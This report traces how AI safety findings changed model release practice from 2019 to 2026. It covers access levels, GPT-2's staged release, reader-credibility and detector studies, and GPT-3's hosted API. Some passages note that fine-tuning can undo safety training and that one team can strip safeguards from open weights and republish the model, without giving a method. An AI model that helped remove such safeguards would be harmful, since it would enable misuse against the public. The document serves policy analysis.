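# How quickly safety findings have changed the way AI models are released, 2019 to 2026

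## What a release norm is and how to time a change in it

A developer releases an AI model when it lets other people use, study or alter it. Some developers keep a model private, some offer it through a website, and some publish its files for anyone to download. A release norm is a release practice that several developers follow and expect of one another. Since 2019 researchers have gathered much evidence on how models can cause harm. Some of it changed release practice quickly, some of it late, and some of it not at all. To tell these cases apart, we need a few technical facts, a way to measure delay and a way to judge what caused a change.

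A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. During training, the developer repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly each time. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and powerful enough computers can run or change the model without asking anyone. Under hosted access, the file stays on the developer's servers, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers.

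Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, for instance to make it better at medical note-taking. Safety training uses the same procedure to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Because it only adjusts the weights, more fine-tuning can undo it. Developers who host a model on their own servers often add a second layer of protection, such as the filters and hidden instructions described in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026). Someone who downloads only the weights does not get that layer.

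### Six levels of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. The levels differ in what outsiders receive, and so in what the developer can still do when somebody finds a problem.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What it can correct | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | All use, since all of it is in-house | Everything | The whole model |
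| Gradual or staged | A smaller model or a smaller circle of users first, more later | Depends on what the current stage hands over | The plan for later stages | Later stages, but no weights already out |
| Hosted | A chat page or an app | Inputs and outputs | Model and filters, for all users at once | Access, for one user or for everyone |
| API | Requests by code, sometimes fine-tuning | Users and their activity, though little of what becomes of the answers | As for hosted, with limits on the rate of requests | As for hosted |
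| Downloadable | The weights | Very little | Only the next version, which users may ignore | The official download page, but no copies |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | Very little | As for downloadable | As for downloadable |

The developer's control drops sharply between API access and downloadable weights. The two levels at which users reach a model on the developer's servers can be grouped here as hosted access, because in both the developer can change the model after people have started using it. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose scores on a test of whether a number is prime differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so scientists can no longer repeat experiments on them. But a developer needs this same control to deal with a safety problem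 after release, and it has no such control over downloaded models, which keep whatever flaws they had on the day of the download.

Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, and a developer can stage a hosted model as easily as a downloadable one. The newer scale from Bengio and colleagues has seven levels, including a separate one for fine-tuning through an API, and treats staging as a strategy rather than a level. A staged release can also fail. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

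Gating, the selection of who gets access, can likewise apply at different levels of release. It works well on a hosted model because the developer can revoke an account. A gated download gives the weights only to applicants whom the developer approves. Solaiman calls this unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers share within their circles and the developer cannot see an approved user pass the file on. Gating still makes the weights harder to get. The level of release also doesn't determine who can use a model in practice. This is the main argument of *Beyond Release* (2025), a later paper on the same subject, which adds resources, ease of use and usefulness as factors that shape the effects of a release. For example, relatively few people can use an openly released model if it is too large for ordinary computers.

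### Why publishing weights cannot be undone

A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can take down its own page, and platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the copies they host. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy can still use it or upload it elsewhere. Releasing a repaired version does not solve the problem, because no one can make users install it, and products that other firms have built on the old weights still have the old flaws.

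*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open-weight releases "one-directional". A developer can keep a model private and publish it later, but once it has released the weights for anyone to download, it can never make the model private again. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, had already described an "access ratchet", in which access widens as a technology becomes easier to use and proves useful to people with bad intentions, and generally cannot narrow again. Copies also cross borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

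A released model file remains available, but availability is not the same as harm. The largest models need costly hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to concentrate among well-resourced groups. However, they note that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

A developer that learns of a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can change the model the same week. If the model is open-weight, the developer can apply the lesson only to its next model, so part of any measured delay is the wait for that release.

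### Openness before 2019

Machine learning had a strong norm of openness before 2019, and researchers defended it. In 2001 the editorial board of a subscription journal resigned and founded a free one, and in 2018 thousands of researchers joined a boycott of a new subscription journal, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code and to share any patents with the world. Actual practice was less open than the norm. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that code accompanied fewer than half of the papers accepted at the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, the field's leading conference. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*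 (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) observed that few laboratories always published enough for others to repeat their work easily, and that the reasons were often practical and commercial. Even so, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) described the step as contrary to recent practice in the field.

### Decisions, norms and rules

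A single decision concerns one developer and one model. Tse and colleagues describe a recent case, Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. That sequence would become a norm if other developers adopted it and came to expect it, so that a developer who skipped it would be expected to explain why. Outsiders can hardly see such an expectation until someone violates it, which is why the 2018 boycott is good evidence of a norm. A law or a regulator imposes a binding rule, and developers must comply whatever they think of the evidence.

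In practice, the line between a norm and a policy is blurred. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked about ethical review before publication and described it as "a strong norm or policy", without distinguishing the two. For its 2019 meeting, NeurIPS told authors that it expected code with accepted papers but did not require it. Pineau and colleagues found that the share of papers with code rose to 74.4%, from less than half the year before. The change was fast even without a requirement, but the policy may not explain all of it, since ICML, another large conference, reached 67% the same year while only encouraging authors to submit code.

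Norms for releasing weights are much less settled. Solaiman noted in 2023 that no standards body existed for responsible release. Three years later, Tse and colleagues still found no consensus on how to manage the risks of open-weight models, and no agreed thresholds written for them. Much of what looks like a norm in this field may therefore be a series of separate decisions. Unlike a decision or a rule, a norm has no date, so anyone timing a change in one has to choose how many developers must adopt a practice before it counts as a norm. That choice affects how fast the change appears to be.

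### Response lag and adoption lag

Response lag is the time from a finding's publication until a developer it concerns first changes its release practice. Adoption lag is the time from publication until several developers follow the new practice or a rule requires it. An invented example shows how much both lags depend on using publication as the starting date.

Suppose a developer's staff discover on 10 January that a few hours of fine-tuning remove the refusals from its open-weight model. They tell nobody outside the company. A university group makes the same discovery and publishes it on 10 June. Newspapers report it on 10 September, and on 10 October the developer announces that it will offer its next model only through hosted access. Two competitors adopt the same policy, the second on 10 April of the following year.

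| Start of the clock | Response lag | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Staff make the discovery (10 January) | 9 months | 15 months |
| The university group publishes (10 June) | 4 months | 10 months |
| Newspapers report it (10 September) | 1 month | 7 months |

Counting from the first date makes the developer appear to have withheld bad news for most of a year, while counting from the last makes it look prompt, though perhaps more worried about headlines than about the flaw. Publication is the most usable of the three dates because outsiders can check it and because competitors could not have acted on a discovery they had no way of knowing about. It makes a developer that knew earlier look faster than it was, so the in-house date, where it is public, should be given beside the official figure. The end date needs the same care, because counting to the actual release adds two months if the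 hosted model does not appear until December.

Medicine has also had trouble timing changes in practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on how long health research takes to reach patients. Three of the estimates it discusses were 17 years, but they measured different parts of the process. One of them added figures from separate studies and reduced a range of 6 to 13 years to a single number; using the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. There was also wide variation around the averages. Evidence for clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack took six years to lead to a standard recommendation, while doctors gave another heart drug preventively for 25 years without evidence that it worked.

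Drug withdrawals are a closer comparison to AI models, because there too harm is found after release. According to the systematic review *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, the median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and three years for drugs launched after 1960. Faster reporting of harm was not associated with faster action afterwards. The comparison is limited because people use up the remaining supply of a drug after its maker stops supplying it, whereas a model file does not run out.

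Findings that have not yet led to a change should also be counted, with their lag recorded as "at least" the number of months so far. Averaging only the findings that led to a change would make developers look faster than they are.

### Three tests of cause

A change that follows a finding may have another cause. The finding is more likely to be the cause if it came before the change, the developer cited it, and no other motive explains the change equally well.

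The order of events can rule out a cause if the dates are right. But dates can easily mislead, as OpenAI's Charter shows. In the Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce publishing in future. Clark (2018), in written testimony to the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018, described the Charter as recently published. OpenAI therefore intended to publish less at least ten months before its decision on GPT-2, and evidence about GPT-2 can at most explain why it acted on that intention then. The opposite mistake can occur when a developer acts on its own unpublished tests. The change then seems to come before the finding, and comparing the dates will wrongly rule the finding out as a cause.

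A citation is better evidence, because it ties a particular finding to a particular decision. But developers may stay silent about a finding because of lawsuits or competitors, and they may have reasons to cite one that did not influence them. *Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018), a review of 144 studies of research and health policy, includes "symbolic" use, in which an official cites research to support a step already taken for other reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya saw the same danger in AI and wanted institutions that would keep laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy. A stated reason may also rest on an analogy instead of a finding. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that the debate on publishing AI research adopted conclusions from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps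 defenders, without showing that they hold for AI.

Other motives are the hardest to rule out, since a commercial one is nearly always plausible. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons for withholding the code and training details that would let others rebuild a model, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied. Some retreats from openness are not linked to any finding. Willison, for example, compared OpenAI's tax filings year by year and noticed that the 2018 filing dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. However, strictly requiring that other motives be ruled out would lead us to conclude that nearly every finding had no influence, even where it was decisive alongside other motives. The underlying difficulty, as Newson and colleagues point out, is that no control case shows what would have happened without the research. The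 best substitute is to compare cases. The evidence is stronger than any press statement when a developer restricts a release to its own disadvantage, or when two developers with different business interests respond alike to the same result.

What a search finds also depends on where it begins. Working backwards from changes in practice reveals the other motives behind them, but misses every finding that changed nothing. Working forwards from findings includes those, but makes research look more important than it was. Newson and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

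None of the three tests covers findings that developers never publish. OpenAI's alignment researchers opened a blog for work that, according to OpenAI's *Hello World*, "otherwise wouldn't have been published", which implies that such results had been staying inside the company. The public also doesn't always learn that a model exists. Solaiman notes that at the far end of the fully closed level, only a select group within the developer knows about a system. If an internal test stopped the release of such a system, outsiders would have no event they could date.

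## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is a language model that continues a piece of text in the same style, often for several paragraphs. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and built it in four sizes, measured by number of parameters (also called weights). Between 14 February and 5 November 2019, a span of 264 days, OpenAI published all four sizes as downloadable files, the smallest first. It held back the larger ones before anyone had shown that they did harm, and gathered most of its evidence during the release.

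| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model | Reasons OpenAI gave for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A research paper and code for generating text | Larger sizes might help people produce deceptive or abusive text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector | Many groups could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a template contract for sharing models | Little sign of misuse, useful applications, talks with other developers |
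| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector | Small gain in credibility over the previous size, and completion of the plan |

OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million, and older accounts still use those figures.

OpenAI developed its plan for a staged release as it went along. In its February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was not releasing the trained model and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update to the same post. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) nevertheless describes February as the first step of a staged process. This report is the fullest record of the episode, and most of its authors worked at OpenAI.

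### What OpenAI knew and what it feared

In February OpenAI knew fairly well what the model could write. GPT-2 had beaten the previous best results on seven of eight standard language tests without being trained for them. Getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water. Staff had fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews to generate reviews with a given star rating. This was the closest thing to a test of misuse in the announcement.

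The harms OpenAI described were conjecture. It wrote that it could "imagine" people using such models to generate misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It reported no tests on readers and no estimate of how much a disinformation campaign would save by using the model. It called its release decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

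Part of the worry was about models that did not exist yet. Clark (2024), who helped make the decision, recalls in *Import AI 375* that OpenAI was already studying how performance rises with model size, and that its staff saw GPT-2 as a precursor to larger models they could build the same way.

The response lag here is zero, because OpenAI published its results and restricted the model on the same day. Those results covered what the model could do, but it was still unknown whether readers would believe its text or whether anyone wanted to misuse it.

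### How far readers believed the text

From May OpenAI shared the unreleased model sizes with outside researchers. It named four partners: Cornell University (readers' reactions to synthetic news), the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism (extremist uses), the University of Texas (detection) and the University of Oregon (bias). According to Solaiman and colleagues, the contracts required partners to report every four weeks and hand over any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), the journal version of the Cornell work, discloses that OpenAI provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement and employed Brundage. The evidence was therefore not fully independent, although the partners reported results that made the model look dangerous.

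Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain, the founder of Politiwatch, surveyed readers twice. *Not Your Father's Bots*, their *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted by Al Majalla, describes the first survey. They gave the version of GPT-2 that was public at the time the first two paragraphs of a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations, and picked the three most convincing. Each of 500 respondents read the two real paragraphs, followed by either one of the three continuations or the rest of the real story. Of those who read the real story, 83% found it credible, compared with 72% for the most credible continuation and 58% for the least credible. About a quarter of those who read the real story said they would share it on social media, as did a similar proportion of those who read the least credible continuation.

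OpenAI quoted the 72% in August, noting that it came from one group of readers. The design favoured GPT-2, since every text opened with real reporting and a person had discarded the 17 weakest continuations. Kreps and McCain chose this design because they expected a propagandist to write the opening and sift the output by hand. They therefore measured what a person could do with GPT-2's help, not how the model would do unattended.

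In their second survey, Kreps and McCain used stories that no human had edited. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a Times article, and a script removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

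The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest, or about 2.7, 2.9 and 3.0 per question on the original four-point scale. The first increase was statistically significant. The second was not, though Kreps and McCain presumed it would be with more respondents. The largest model also received full marks on all three questions from 19 of its 200 readers, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. The researchers surveyed the models one after another, so differences between the groups of readers could explain part of the small gap between the two largest models.

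Many respondents wrote that they could not follow the story's logic, and some suspected it was fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it.

### Detection, propaganda and talk of misuse

Readers could not reliably spot synthetic text, but that would matter less if software could. In May OpenAI published a simple detector that compared how often words and pairs of words occur. In a test where guessing would score 50%, it was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest. For the November release OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model better suited to classifying text than to writing it, and reached about 95% accuracy on text from the largest model. Accuracy was lower on short texts, passing 90% only at around 70 words. Fine-tuning GPT-2 also made its text harder to detect. When OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, the accuracy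 of one of the company's earlier detectors fell to 76%.

OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector to be used alone. For example, suppose a platform receives 10,000 articles, of which 100 are synthetic, and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It catches 95 of the synthetic articles but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five out of six flagged articles are human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

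The Middlebury team tested whether extremists could adapt the model. It collected texts from four ideologies (white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism), fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each, and generated about 50 outputs per copy from the same opening phrase. An "ideology score" would have been imprecise, so the researchers compared the characteristic vocabulary of each set and had an algorithm sort the outputs by topic. The outputs separated fairly cleanly by ideology. There were slips, as when the white-supremacist copy argued against Christianity for a few lines before returning to its theme. (GPT-2 had no safety training to remove, unlike the models in later fine-tuning studies.)

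The team had not yet asked any readers whether they found the propaganda genuine or persuasive. It ran some outputs through Grover, a detector from another group, which classified most of them as human writing. But Grover almost never flagged text that people had written, so the researchers argued that if it flagged even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, investigators would have reason to suspect a machine.

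OpenAI also watched public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people, most with little technical knowledge, discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, which means the warning itself had attracted some of the interest. By November OpenAI had seen talk of spam and phishing but no code or actual misuse.

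This kind of monitoring can catch amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect a government or criminal group working in private. They knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2. Until August, hardly anyone outside OpenAI and its partners had the two larger sizes, so the absence of misuse was weak evidence about their risks.

### Whether the findings decided the releases

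OpenAI explained each step in public, so we can compare what it had learned with what it did. Its main argument for releasing the 355-million-parameter model in May was that many groups could already train something as capable. It also judged this model riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest.

In August OpenAI wrote that the research on credibility made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In the same post it released the 774-million-parameter model. It planned to publish the largest model within a few months. It said that a partner's finding, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, could change that plan, but did not say what kind of finding would be enough.

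In November, OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing the full model. Its output was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter model, which made OpenAI "more inclined to release". OpenAI also wanted to finish its original plan so that other developers would have a complete test case to learn from.

Evidence on credibility thus counted against release in August and in favour of it in November, because the comparison had changed. In August OpenAI compared synthetic text with a real newspaper article, and in November it compared the largest model with one it had already published. The largest model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model, a statistically significant difference, so the same survey would have been an argument for caution if OpenAI had skipped the August stage. Staged release makes such shifts likely, since each step raises the baseline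 for judging the next.

Competition is another possible explanation. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* presented CTRL, a model from September 2019, as the largest language model yet released to the public. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models had come out since August, so withholding its own model by then gave very little protection.

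The findings pass two of the tests of cause from the previous section, because they came before the final release and OpenAI cited them. They fail the third, because the plan and the rival models explain that release at least as well. OpenAI seems to have looked for a reason to stop and decided that weak detection and custom-made propaganda were not strong enough reasons. A spam operation running on the 774-million-parameter model might have been, but none turned up, so that commitment was never tested.

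### Copies of the model

Outsiders could estimate the price of copying GPT-2 almost at once. On 15 February, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that eighty rented graphics processors could train it in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He based this on OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight processors a month to train and had about a tenth as many parameters. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

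By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Their restraint is better evidence of a norm than a statement of principle would be, but it is not conclusive, because some of the systems were proprietary and their owners had commercial reasons to keep them private.

The restraint ended the same month, when a team at Brown University published the weights of its own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students with no earlier experience of language modelling trained it. They rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, adapted Grover's published code and used about $50,000 worth of computing time, which Google provided. The copy performed about as well as the original on most of the test datasets. The team argued that many others could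 train such a model and that defenders needed strong generators to build detectors. It had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers with technical questions, without success. In practice, OpenAI's restriction on models of this size and quality held for about six months. For the last two months or so that OpenAI withheld its model, people could download a comparable one elsewhere.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had decided in June not to release his own replication of GPT-2. According to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, he first announced on Twitter that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance. He explained his reasons at length, asked for counterarguments, and talked with OpenAI staff and other researchers before changing his mind. He still did not think GPT-2 was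 especially dangerous, but he had been persuaded that researchers should be free to delay a release over safety concerns without ridicule, and that this had to become normal before a truly dangerous model appeared.

He gave up little, since his copy turned out to be far weaker than OpenAI's and, he thought, no more dangerous than the smallest official version. He called the decision mostly symbolic. Still, he followed a norm that he doubted was needed in this case, though no finding about GPT-2 required it.

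### Who followed OpenAI's example

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur". Within six months, three other developers limited their own releases. In May, Hugging Face released a conversational demo based on GPT-2, described how people could misuse it, and held back the larger model. In August, the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM. It noted that versions of GPT-2 and Grover of the same size were already public, and based its limit on them.

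The closest imitation was the release of Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news, which the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced in May. They published the smaller versions but shared the largest only with approved applicants, and over 30 research teams received it. Rowan Zellers, who helped make Grover, writes in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that OpenAI's experiment partly inspired the decision to share the largest model with researchers. Zellers found it slow to check every applicant and thought it wrong that a single team had made up the rules. The restriction covered only the weights. Grover's code was public, and the Brown students used it to build their full-size copy of GPT-2.

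Like OpenAI, Salesforce published an analysis of the social effects of such models, but it released its own model, CTRL, at full size without first withholding it. Solaiman and colleagues consider this decision a trial of a review process that grew out of work at the Partnership on AI, an organisation whose partners include Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon.

If adoption by three developers is enough for a norm, staged release took about six months to become one. But developers had no agreed test for when to withhold a model or for how long. OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with its next language model, GPT-3, which it offered through hosted access.

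### The dispute over withholding

Howard reported that academic language specialists had reacted mostly negatively. They said that the model was just a larger version of a known design, and that OpenAI had kept it secret to get publicity. Howard thought the first complaint missed the point, because showing that something is possible is often the most important step in developing a technology, and the samples astonished people outside the field.

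The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected more to how OpenAI had acted. OpenAI had given journalists access to the full model before the announcement while refusing it to academics, and the press wrote about a robot apocalypse when nobody could check the claims. OpenAI had also published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment. EFF rejected the comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has repaired it. Nobody could issue a repair for convincing fake text, and in February OpenAI had set no date for a full release. EFF feared most for the culture of openness, because large companies already had reasons to keep their research private and OpenAI had given them a respectable one. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* added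 that other researchers could not fully verify the results.

The partnerships that OpenAI announced in May addressed part of this criticism. They gave a few academics access on OpenAI's terms and produced the kind of measurements that had been missing in February.

Eric Zelikman, then a student at Stanford, defended the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He mainly feared astroturfing, the faking of popular support, which takes only short, varied comments rather than long, coherent articles. Yet he expected someone to put a copy online within months, so his case did not depend on keeping the model secret. He considered GPT-2 a "toy example" with real but limited consequences, on which researchers could practise before a more dangerous model arrived. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain also approved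 of the delay because it gave OpenAI time to monitor use and prepare safeguards.

Both camps expected others to replicate the model quickly, but they drew opposite conclusions from this. Critics thought withholding the model mainly hurt those who could not afford their own. Howard thought a foreign government was the most likely serious abuser, and a government could easily find $100,000, while small laboratories working on defences could not. Defenders valued the few months' warning and the rehearsal. Howard could not decide between the two positions because he expected release to bring misuse sooner and secrecy to leave fewer defences.

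The delay produced detectors, reader surveys, a contract that others could reuse and several rounds of discussion about publication. Whether that justified nine months of restricted research depends on how much of this work carried over to later models, which nobody could have measured in 2019. But the rehearsal argument had a weakness that was visible at the time, because OpenAI had presented the delay to the public as a response to danger, and people might well take the next warning less seriously if that danger failed to appear.

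### Clark's retrospective

By 2024 Clark had moved to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and his judgment of the episode was harsher than that in the official record. Every misuse on the February list had happened, he wrote, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and with less effect than he had expected. The most disruptive use so far, which OpenAI had not listed, was the mass production of low-grade content to earn money online. He traced the error to the fact that he and his colleagues had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the model. Few groups had that much skill, and misuse spread when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let people without any skill use the technology.

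Clark also conceded that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its claims. For instance, it had warned of impersonation but had not tested for it. He made an exception for the comparison of synthetic and real news, which had added some facts to the debate. His admission is more credible than the same complaint from an opponent because he had helped make the original decision.

His suspicion that the staged release provoked replications is harder to accept in full. He thinks CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover were built to prove OpenAI wrong, and that fewer copies would have been made if OpenAI had simply published the model. The Brown students behind OpenGPT-2 did set out to show that OpenAI's strategy rested on a false premise. But the explanation fits Grover badly, because Zellers credits OpenAI with inspiring the way his team shared its largest model. Salesforce said its aim with CTRL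 was better control over what a model writes.

Clark's last argument was that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years, so even a complete and lasting ban on publishing models like GPT-2 would have achieved little. To be cautious, he doubled a public estimate of GPT-2's training cost to $100,000, and he put the cost of training an equivalent model in 2024 at no more than $500. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put it at about $20.

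## The move to hosted access, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 generates text in the same way as GPT-2 but has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. OpenAI described it in a paper in late May 2020 and opened hosted access through an API on 11 June, at first in a private beta for approved users. OpenAI had published the largest GPT-2 only seven months earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that a laboratory that had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse now wanted to sell one.

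OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights. The first was that selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights. The third was that OpenAI could respond to misuse of an API but could not take back a published model.

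OpenAI cited no new evidence of harm when it gave these reasons. The argument about misuse had applied equally to GPT-2, which OpenAI still published in full. The GPT-3 paper reported that readers could barely tell the model's short news articles from human ones, but OpenAI did not mention this result when it explained the API. Measured from that paper, the response lag would be two weeks, which is too short to build a commercial product. OpenAI must therefore have chosen hosted access earlier, for reasons that included whatever its staff already knew about the model.

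### How OpenAI controlled access and then loosened it

OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access by September 2020. Accepted developers could experiment freely but needed OpenAI's approval before offering a product to the public. Reviewers asked how risky the product was, who would use it, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and above all how open-ended it was. By that standard, a tool that answers customers' questions from a company's help pages is easier to approve than a website that writes whatever a visitor asks for. Developers could improve their chances of approval by limiting output length, filtering outputs, or having a person check them.

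By March 2021 more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3 and producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI was still reviewing each one, and it red-teamed some, deliberately trying to make them behave harmfully. It had also built a filter that labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and had set it to err on the side of caution, accepting more false alarms.

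The waiting list ended on 18 November 2021, 17 months after the launch, and developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to its progress on safeguards, such as the filter and newer models that followed instructions better. It continued to review finished products and published a list of banned content that included campaign material, spam and malware. It banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful cases from acceptable ones, and said it intended to relax such bans as the system improved.

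The review lasted until 1 March 2023, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited in Gizmodo (2023). OpenAI said that better automated monitoring had allowed it to end the review. It also said that the overwhelming majority of applications had passed, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. The high approval rate could mean that the review deterred bad applications, or that it had never been very strict.

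OpenAI went through the same steps faster with its image generator DALL·E 2, taking about six months compared with 17 for GPT-3. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that access began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in March 2022 and expanded by a thousand users a week in April. Sign-up opened in September, by which time DALL·E 2 had over 1.5 million users. OpenAI had more experience by then, but it also had a competitor in Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download.

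### The misuse OpenAI found

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers almost two years of running the API, during which the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had focused its forecasts on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) and on malware written with Codex, its model for computer code. Many of the cases it found involved other uses, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, which it had either not anticipated or not expected to be so common.

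OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 reflected forecasts of how it would be misused. Influence campaigns had employed people to write long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts as a trial, and found that the caps made little difference to how often users broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger, much as Eric Zelikman had argued about GPT-2. The trial clearly changed OpenAI's view of what to guard against, but OpenAI gave no dates that would show how quickly.

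OpenAI could observe all this directly because it hosted the model, whereas with GPT-2 it had depended on public forums. However, its account gives no breakdown by type of misuse, and OpenAI said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics on incidents. The review had already screened out many of the most open-ended products, so the cases in the account came from a filtered group of users. A competent influence operation would also be harder to spot than someone advertising a fake cure. The forecasts were a poor guide to everyday enforcement, but they may have been right about which misuse would do the most damage.

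The company also admitted that it had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It acknowledged that it had been slow to act where it lacked a clear policy.

OpenAI later used this experience to argue for releasing models sooner. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's caution over GPT-2 as suited to a world in which artificial general intelligence arrives in one sudden jump and developers can only prepare by practising beforehand. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and prefers to learn from each one in use, a principle it calls "iterative deployment".

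### What other developers did with similar models

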